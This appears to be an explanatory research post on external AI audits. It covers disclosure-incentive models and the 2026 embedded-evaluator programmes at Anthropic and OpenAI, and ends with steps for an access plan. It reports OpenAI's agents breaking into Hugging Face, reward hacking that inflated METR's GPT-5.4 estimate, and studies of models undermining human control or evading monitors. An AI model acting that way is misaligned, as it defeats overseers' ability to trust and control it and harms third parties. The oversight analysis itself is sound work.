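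Polinsky and Shavell prove that the value of testing is always lower under a duty to disclose, but it need not fall to zero, as it does in the example. A firm that knows the risk can set a better price. If demand is linear, this makes testing worth half as much to the firm as to society. A test can also prevent a bad release. If releasing the product in the example costs 70, a developer that must disclose everything can still cancel when it learns the product is unsafe, so testing raises its average profit from 10 to 15.

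Either a duty to disclose or permission to stay silent can be better for society overall. A duty reveals bad results and protects untested products from undeserved suspicion. Permission to stay silent leads to more tests, but buyers hear only about the good results. That makes it a poor choice if disclosure is meant to find dangers. It seems a better choice if the developer fixes the faults it finds, which Polinsky and Shavell's model doesn't allow.

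### When less testing is no loss

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had reached a different conclusion. In its model, people who may stay silent gather too much information, and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. In the first version of the example, the test changes no decision, so it benefits only the seller, yet a seller facing suspicious buyers would pay up to 20 for it. Discouraging such a test is good. But AI safety tests can affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards, so losing one is more serious.

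Shavell assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before testing, but Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption. Their seller has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If sellers must disclose what a surveyor finds, those with the worst suspicions may not hire one, because buyers may assume that a house that hasn't been investigated is average. A rule that lets sellers stay silent can then be better, for example if it leads more of them to investigate and repair the damage before the sale.

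AI developers are often in this seller's position. Engineers who have watched a model do something alarming may prefer not to commission the test that would confirm it. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose only after the sale, which discourages investigation less than immediate disclosure does. For an AI model, auditors could then learn of a danger after the release, so a delayed duty seems suitable only for minor faults.

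A duty to disclose does the least harm when it covers test results that already exist. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) finds that mandatory disclosure is best for information a party already has, but that it is best for information the party must seek only under strong conditions. Even if a duty covers only existing results, a developer that expects another such demand next year may test less.

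Harsher penalties for withholding results may not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) presents a model in which sellers disclose less often when damages rise or when they are more likely to be caught. This is likely because the damages go to buyers, who will pay more for a silent seller's product if they expect compensation. A fine paid to the state would probably not have this effect.

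### Repairs, liability and required tests

The argument that disclosure deters testing is weaker if the developer can fix the problems it finds. The table below uses the first version of the example, without the release cost. It assumes that few firms test, so a product with no disclosed test results still sells for about 80, and that a repair makes an unsafe product worth 100. Each entry is how much a test adds to the developer's expected revenue, after repair costs.

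| Cost of repair | Silence allowed | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| No repair possible | 10 (developer hides the fault) | 0 (developer reveals the fault) |
| 30 | 10 (developer hides the fault) | 5 (developer repairs the fault) |
| 15 | 12.5 (developer repairs the fault) | 12.5 (developer repairs the fault) |

If the repair is cheap, the duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing. In the middle row, fewer developers test under the duty, but those that find the fault repair it. A developer allowed to stay silent would instead sell the faulty product for 80, because a repair would cost 30 and raise the price by only 20, to 100.

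A developer may also want to avoid harm for its own sake, or fear for its reputation. Either motive makes a test more valuable under both rules, because the developer can prevent harm only if it knows about the fault. But these motives encourage testing only for harm that the developer expects to care about or pay for, and they don't stop it from testing in private and hiding the result.

Only some forms of legal liability help. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless in making the product. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms then take proper care, so they never have to pay and remain as reluctant to test as before. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all harm, careless or not. Customers expect full compensation, so a bad test result doesn't lower demand, and a disclosure requirement doesn't affect testing.

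Strict liability would be less effective for AI if the worst harms cost more than a developer could pay. Many victims might also be people who aren't customers. Customers who don't bear the risk have less reason to pay extra for safety, so their response to disclosed test results would do little to reward or punish the developer. The developer would mostly fear the reactions of regulators and the public.

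Polinsky and Shavell write that required tests would remove the conflict if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they give examples of real rules that fall far short of this. US regulations require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. Mattress manufacturers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for poisonous smoke. Under an AI rule, a developer could also run the required test half-heartedly and get a reassuring result.

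A duty to disclose also works only if someone can tell whether a result exists. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out by compelling testimony under oath, but that a private certifier can't. AI auditors are more like the private certifier unless a law or contract gives them a reliable record of every test.

Auditors aren't buyers, though, and confidentiality weakens the disincentive to test. In the example without repairs, if a bad result shown to one auditor becomes public half of the time, the test is worth 5 to the developer, compared with 10 if the developer may stay silent and nothing if it must tell everyone. If three auditors see the result and each independently has an even chance of making it public, the value drops to 1.25. So giving every auditor the same results may improve the audit of existing tests but discourage new ones.

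These are all theoretical results, and they don't show how much testing a disclosure duty would deter at an AI company.

### Safety work that follows the auditors

Developers may also respond by moving safety work towards whatever auditors can observe most accurately. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who receives a noisy figure for each of several kinds of harm, such as the rate at which a screening system wrongly rejects members of a particular group. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits what published figures reveal about any one person in the data.

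The auditor has a limited privacy budget, which it can spend to make some figures less noisy, and a limited capacity to follow up on them. For each harm *j*, a visibility score *ηⱼ* multiplies the share of follow-up by the informativeness of the figure. The developer sees the auditor's plan and then chooses its safety work to minimise

Σ *ηⱼ* × (harm *j* that remains) + cost of safety work

The auditor gives each harm a weight *wⱼ* for its social importance and wants to minimise

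Σ *wⱼ*(1 − *ηⱼ*) × (harm *j* that remains)

The developer counts harm only to the extent that it is visible, so it does more work on the visible kinds. One worked example has three harms of size 1, and the first matters three times as much as the others.

| | Equal attention | Most attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 33% each | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Safety work | 0.18 each | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
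| Harm that remains | 0.84 each | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Remaining harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Auditor's objective | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The second plan improves the auditor's objective by 17%, but the weighted harm falls by only 5%, and the unweighted total rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Much of the improvement comes from the auditor seeing the important harm better rather than the developer reducing it. Burnat and Davidson caution against reading the objective as the expected amount of undetected harm.

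The paper proves two main results about the developer's response. The first applies when two harms are equal and the developer uses its whole safety budget. If one harm is less visible and counts at least as much in the auditor's objective after adjusting for visibility, the developer's response makes that objective worse than dividing safety work equally would. This happens because safety work has diminishing returns. For example, with a budget of 1 and the paper's cost formula, equal work leaves 37% of each harm, while shifting work towards the visible harm might leave 30% of it and 47% of the other.

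The second result is a counterexample showing that auditing each harm in proportion to its size isn't always best. In it, two harms are equally large, but the figure for one becomes informative faster as the auditor spends more of the privacy budget on it. Starting from an equal split, the auditor does better by moving some of the budget to the other figure.

The claimed size of the benefit comes only from simulations. Burnat and Davidson wrote an algorithm that adjusts the auditor's plan to the developer's expected response. Compared with giving every harm equal attention, it improved the auditor's objective by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. In the second case, it also did 13–20% better than dividing attention in proportion to each harm's importance. With the tightest privacy budget, the plans performed about equally well. The simulated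 developers followed the model's assumptions exactly, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way.

Unequal disclosure can change where a developer directs its work even without privacy noise. If a biology auditor receives full transcripts and a cybersecurity auditor receives a summary, a developer that wants good reports has more reason to work on biology. Developers that write their own access plans can also disclose least where they are weakest. In the model, by contrast, the auditor controls the plan. Unannounced samples might help, because the developer couldn't shift its work in advance, but the model doesn't cover them.

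### Scores for missing information

An auditor that doesn't get the information it wants still has to reach a conclusion. It can assume the worst, which encourages disclosure but produces scores that readers can't take at face value. Or it can give its best guess, which is more useful as an estimate of risk but leaves a developer that is doing surprisingly badly better off saying nothing. Buck describes this as a choice between incentive compatibility and calibration.

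Suppose that security scores of 40, 60 and 80 are equally common, and that half of the developers at each score have a legitimate reason they can't disclose their security measures, such as the risk of helping attackers. The rest disclose only if it raises an auditor's estimate of their score. The auditor's best guess for a silent developer is then 55, because the silent group combines developers who can't disclose, whose scores average 60, with developers who scored 40 and chose not to disclose. Staying silent raises the auditor's estimate of this second group by 15 points.

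If the auditor gives every silent developer a score of 40, nobody gains by hiding results. But if the bad performers therefore disclose, only developers with a legitimate reason stay silent, and their true average is 60. The score is then 20 points too low on average, so the penalty is least accurate when it is most effective at deterring hiding.

An auditor can also lose influence by giving inaccurate scores. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible or useful. A developer's employees know what the auditor didn't see, so the developer can easily dismiss such a score in front of them. This matters if the auditor hopes to persuade those employees. But if the auditor gives a developer the benefit of the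 doubt, the developer has little reason to disclose more, and the auditor's guesses will stay inaccurate.

Buck thinks scores that can be used to rank developers against each other are good for putting pressure on companies, but probably bad for an auditor who relies on private information, because they give a developer more to lose by sharing.

Worst-case scoring has another drawback when some auditors get more information than others. An auditor who saw less will give the same model a lower score, and the developer can dismiss that score as uninformed and advertise the higher one. Auditors could reduce this problem if each published a best estimate of the risk and a separate grade for the access it was given. The developer would still lose something by withholding material, and readers could tell a dangerous model from a secretive company. However, many people will look at only one of the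 two numbers, and a developer with a good estimate and a poor access grade will quote the estimate.

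## What AI companies gave outside evaluators in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models or reviewed what developers had written about them. Two developers then invited evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one organisation far more access than any other organisation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave four organisations separate tasks, with different material for each.

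Both programmes followed a security failure. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later compared that promise with what OpenAI delivered.

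### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for about a year. Anthropic sets out its case about a risk, and METR judges it using material that isn't public. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials. METR assessed the argument and the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. When METR reviewed another report's section on automated research, it had five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

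METR tries to mark the places where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know for which conclusions.

These reviews start from a case the developer wrote, so they are better suited to finding a bad argument than a fault the developer left out. The draft internal review could help METR by pointing out weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had noticed. It could also steer METR towards those weaknesses and away from others, much as false assurances steered the code-checking models in Liu and Gao's experiments.

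METR has also tested some of Anthropic's safeguards directly. It says one staff member spent three weeks attacking internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that hands-on access to safeguards is worth having, though nobody tested whether a reviewer could have found the same vulnerabilities from documents alone.

### One evaluator at four developers

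METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It involved one evaluator and several developers, the reverse of the usual arrangement. METR wanted to know how much risk misalignment posed, meaning that the agents pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

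When four developers give one evaluator, METR, the same kind of material, differences between the results are less likely to come from differences between auditors. But a blind spot at METR would affect all four assessments, and METR learns the secrets of four competitors.

METR states in the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. This tells readers more than the redactions alone would, because METR has seen the redacted material. The statement reveals nothing confidential about the developer, and an evaluator who couldn't honestly make it would have to explain why.

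### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders got access to a real incident when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that the investigators were two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

If all three came every day, they spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, which understates their effort because they could do some of the work elsewhere. They had far more material than they could read, and they acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs often lacked key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

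So limited reading time seriously constrained the investigators, perhaps more than OpenAI's willingness to disclose did. More records might have added little if the same three people still had only six days. A second team with a different share of the records could have helped more, as in the earlier example where neither auditor had time to read all 1,000 documents. But if both teams had delegated their reading to the same AI agents, they would probably have missed many of the same things.

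The return visits also matter because investigators can't know on the first day which records they will need. Under an agreement that fixed their access in advance, they would have had to guess.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. It chose embedded evaluators so that they could see this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

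Anthropic's agreement with METR followed a disagreement over who controls the findings. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

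Anthropic is developing three levels:

| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | None named by Reuters | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | METR | Employee-like | Similar to level 2 |

The AL1 to AL3 scale of Charnock and colleagues grades access to a model and information about it. Anthropic's levels also grade freedom to publish, so an evaluator given more access also gets more of that freedom. The likely reason is that the levels measure trust, and that Anthropic trusts METR more after a year of reviews. One might expect the opposite arrangement, since an evaluator that has seen fewer secrets can leak fewer and would seem to need less supervision when it publishes.

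#### What METR receives and what Anthropic withholds

Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR can publish its analyses of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

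Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR had assessed three of Anthropic's competitors earlier in the year. An evaluator can probably check most safety claims without knowing the architecture. The architecture could matter for a claim that monitors can read a model's reasoning, because that depends partly on whether the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it.

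The METR team's work is also hidden from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, since six people hold the secrets instead of a whole organisation. But it may stop METR from combining complementary evidence. If a colleague outside the team noticed something odd in a public model, and the explanation was in a training record only the team could see, perhaps no one would see both.

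#### SecureBio and Accenture

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

A trial period like this lets a developer find out at little risk whether an evaluator can keep secrets. It also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because the company whose work it criticises will decide on its promotion and, for now, on whether the criticism is published at all. Granting the right to publish from the start, and adding sensitive material later, would remove some of this pressure.

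Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a separate agreement with Anthropic from September. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, try to get past those safeguards, and assess alignment. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. In October, Reuters described Anthropic's partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

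Accenture knows how businesses use AI, so it may notice faults that a research nonprofit wouldn't think to look for. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and it may have more to lose than METR if a report frightens customers. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

#### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the agreement and hoped it would become standard, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a company of this kind. He argued that employee-level access gives the team as much to read as an employee has, and that they must also design their own tests. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place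 inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's argument about capacity. That argument is a reason to add people, but it applies whether they join METR's team or work separately. More METR staff could divide the reading and discuss it freely, whereas a second organisation would be more likely to make different mistakes. SecureBio's review may already provide some of the benefit of a second organisation. METR's broad access probably lets it see much of the same evidence on biological weapons, but SecureBio brings expertise that METR may lack.

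### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already divided work among outside testers for GPT-5, with separate assessments of dangers such as deception, offensive hacking and help with laboratory work, according to the company. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about whether a model was ready for release, because that finding is most useful to the public before the release.

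On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms from that announcement, as quoted in the press, with those the assessors published.

| Assessor | What it examines | Material | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff | Six people, four months |
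| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI's largest run of its kind |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's own |

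#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the broadest of the four tasks. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that Apollo will investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to provide several kinds of evidence on these questions, an arrangement close to a division by claim.

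Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining topics. Under the terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

The terms for talks with staff are stricter. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee says that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can report this if OpenAI attests to it or the logs show it. Otherwise, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

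The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes. It also makes interviews useful mainly as tips about where to look, so their value depends on access to records. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. If OpenAI withheld the logs on one of these grounds and declined to attest, the switched-off monitor would not appear in Apollo's report.

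#### METR at OpenAI

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. The companies have preliminarily agreed on another assessment that would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they haven't agreed on its scope.

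OpenAI stated in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, according to Mowshowitz, also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

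METR chooses its questions, but can ask only about the one training run the agreement covers. A large run is a sensible choice because a fault there could affect important models. But even a perfect audit of that run would reveal little about faults in other training or in how OpenAI uses its models.

#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the most detailed account of its terms with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will work on site and see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

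Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That record should make OpenAI more hesitant to refuse requests, and it gives readers some idea of what the audit could have missed.

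If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

The public will get less information than the board committee. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If an alignment test worked well on released models but failed on the internal one, the committee would learn about it and the public wouldn't. It is hard to defend this restriction by arguing that such results are always too sensitive to publish, because METR published a report on the risks of AI agents used internally at four companies, including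 OpenAI. Apollo also plans to report publicly on internal deployment.

Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027. OpenAI has said the assessment will include information about how test results affect release decisions.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

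Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, and it isn't a criticism, since the work could prevent more harm than a public report would. But a consultant who helps fix a training run isn't well placed to assure the public that the run was safe. Counting Goodfire as a fourth auditor would overstate how much independent checking there is.

### The gap between the promise and the agreements

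The main criticism of OpenAI's programme is that it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

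Even approved assessors can't always talk freely with a company's staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list of approved contacts approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely to want OpenAI involved. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to the embedded METR team.

The assessors acknowledge that their access was limited. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo called its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Apollo regards the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

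OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning. Its spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

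Both descriptions can be true. Access to unreleased models and training records is extensive, but an employee can also overhear a worried conversation or open a document that nobody thought to list. The agreed material may be enough to answer a defined question, such as whether one training run rewarded deception, but it probably isn't enough to find faults that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's point about standards is accurate, and Anthropic had written the same in September. But Altman's promise didn't depend on a standard, and Anthropic gave METR much broader access without one.

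Mother Jones objects that OpenAI dictated different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. An assessor of alignment tests and an assessor of a training run need different records, so giving them different material is easy to justify. It is harder to justify different publication rights, which also make the reports difficult to compare. For example, Transluce's report will omit internal-only models because of its contract, regardless of what the assessors found.

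A more serious problem may be that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None is a general review of incidents either, although METR had asked for one. Shortly before OpenAI announced the agreements, California's attorney general sued the company and, according to ITPro, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An auditor with access to the incident reports could help establish whether this allegation is accurate. Adding a fifth assessor of models would not fill these gaps.

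### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn, between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

Mowshowitz reports that the researchers were fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the firings were justified.

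The researchers emphasise that OpenAI retreated from its promise. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. All three argue that the new programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

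These accounts could both be true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also have been backing away from broad access. Outsiders can't tell whether there was a breach, or how serious it was, without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules applied. The researchers have a reason to portray their former employer unfavourably, and OpenAI has a reason to present a disagreement about openness as a breach of confidentiality.

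The dismissals could affect audits whichever account is right. Mowshowitz expects them to discourage other employees from speaking to outside evaluators. The effect will be strongest if staff don't know exactly what they may say, because staying silent is then safest even when sharing would be allowed. Even an assessor's approved contacts may answer every question without volunteering any other information.

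### Two allocations side by side

Anthropic gives METR far more access than it gives SecureBio, and probably more than it gives Accenture. OpenAI gives its assessors specialist parts that overlap somewhat, and none of them has nearly as much access as METR has at Anthropic. The table compares the three agreements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
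|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope | METR can assess risks, incidents and practices | The agreement sets four questions | The agreement covers OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share | OpenAI approves the contacts | OpenAI approves the contacts |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal material, architecture | Material it considers infeasible, insecure or proprietary to share | Anything outside the agreed access |
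| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Main limit on publication | The redactions | Staff statements need an attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator publicise the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's assessments depend on one another more than the separate agreements suggest. Apollo will examine whether strong tests provoke subversion, while Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. If Transluce discovers that a test misses a certain kind of deception, Apollo should give less weight to good results on that test. Transluce's six weeks end in January, when Apollo should still be at work, so there is time for one to inform the other. OpenAI's published protocols have headings for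 scope, security, disputes, staff discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for exchanges between assessors. (A rule on this could still appear under one of those headings.)

None of these cases tests one allocation against another, because the companies, evaluators, questions, working time and publication rights all differ. Suppose METR reports five serious faults at Anthropic and OpenAI's assessors report three between them. If Anthropic had 20 such faults and OpenAI had five, METR would have found 25% and OpenAI's assessors 60%, so the longer list would come from the less effective audit. Nobody knows the real number of faults at either company, and redactions could shorten either list.

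Anthropic's arrangement could provide a modest test. If METR and SecureBio separately assessed the evidence on biological weapons that SecureBio is reviewing, before either saw the other's conclusions, comparing their assessments would show how much a specialist with narrow access adds to a generalist with broad access. If Anthropic later gave SecureBio more access, SecureBio could record which new findings depended on it. One evaluator looking at two reports is a very small sample, but the evaluator and the developer would stay the same while the access changed.

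## Drawing up an access plan for several auditors

A developer that negotiates with each auditor separately can easily end up with a safety claim that nobody checks, as OpenAI did with its safety commitments. An access plan reduces this risk by covering all the auditors in one document. Before the audit begins, it states who will see what, how they will see it and what would change the arrangement.

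The plan involves ten decisions. Their order matters because a developer needs to list the claims and the evidence, and know the legal minimum, before it can sensibly decide who should see the evidence on each claim.

### What law and voluntary commitments require

Illinois has the most specific rules. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

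The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can require it to read material on site and can restrict notes and copies. The auditor's report must describe the nature of the information it reviewed. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving the report and explain any redactions as far as secrecy allows. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act lists a missing audit as a violation, but not a refusal to show the auditor a document, so a court might have to decide whether an audit done without that document satisfies the act.

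The audit mainly covers whether the developer followed its published safety framework and the act's reporting rules. The act refers throughout to "a third party" and has no rule for several auditors, so a developer that voluntarily hired a second auditor could apparently limit that auditor's access as much as it wanted.

California's two laws, both dated 9 September 2026, regulate auditors more than their access to information. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law, and they must meet standards of independence. Neither summary mentions a duty to give auditors access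 or a rule for several auditors.

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with legal duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. With some exceptions, signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to give outside evaluators adequate access and time. They also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with few safeguards. The code allows different numbers of evaluators for different versions, but it gives no guidance on how to divide internal test results among them.

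Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Press accounts mention no terms for what the auditor may see or how several auditors should share the work.

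### Claims, evidence and sensitivity

#### 1. List the safety claims

The developer's main choice is how broad to make each claim. "Our model can't break into a company's network" is too broad, because the result depends on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by UK AISI in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor could check a narrower claim, such as that the model failed with 100 million tokens and a particular set of tools.

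OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. These need different tests, so a claim that mixes them should be split. The list should also include claims about the company, such as whether it followed its release procedure.

If nobody can say what finding would make a claim false, the claim is too vague. A list that contains only claims the developer has already tested successfully is also a bad sign, so the auditors should be able to add claims to it.

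#### 2. List the evidence for each claim

The developer should list the ways a claim could be false and the information that would reveal each one. The list should include test scores and the transcripts behind them. For example, METR's tests of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

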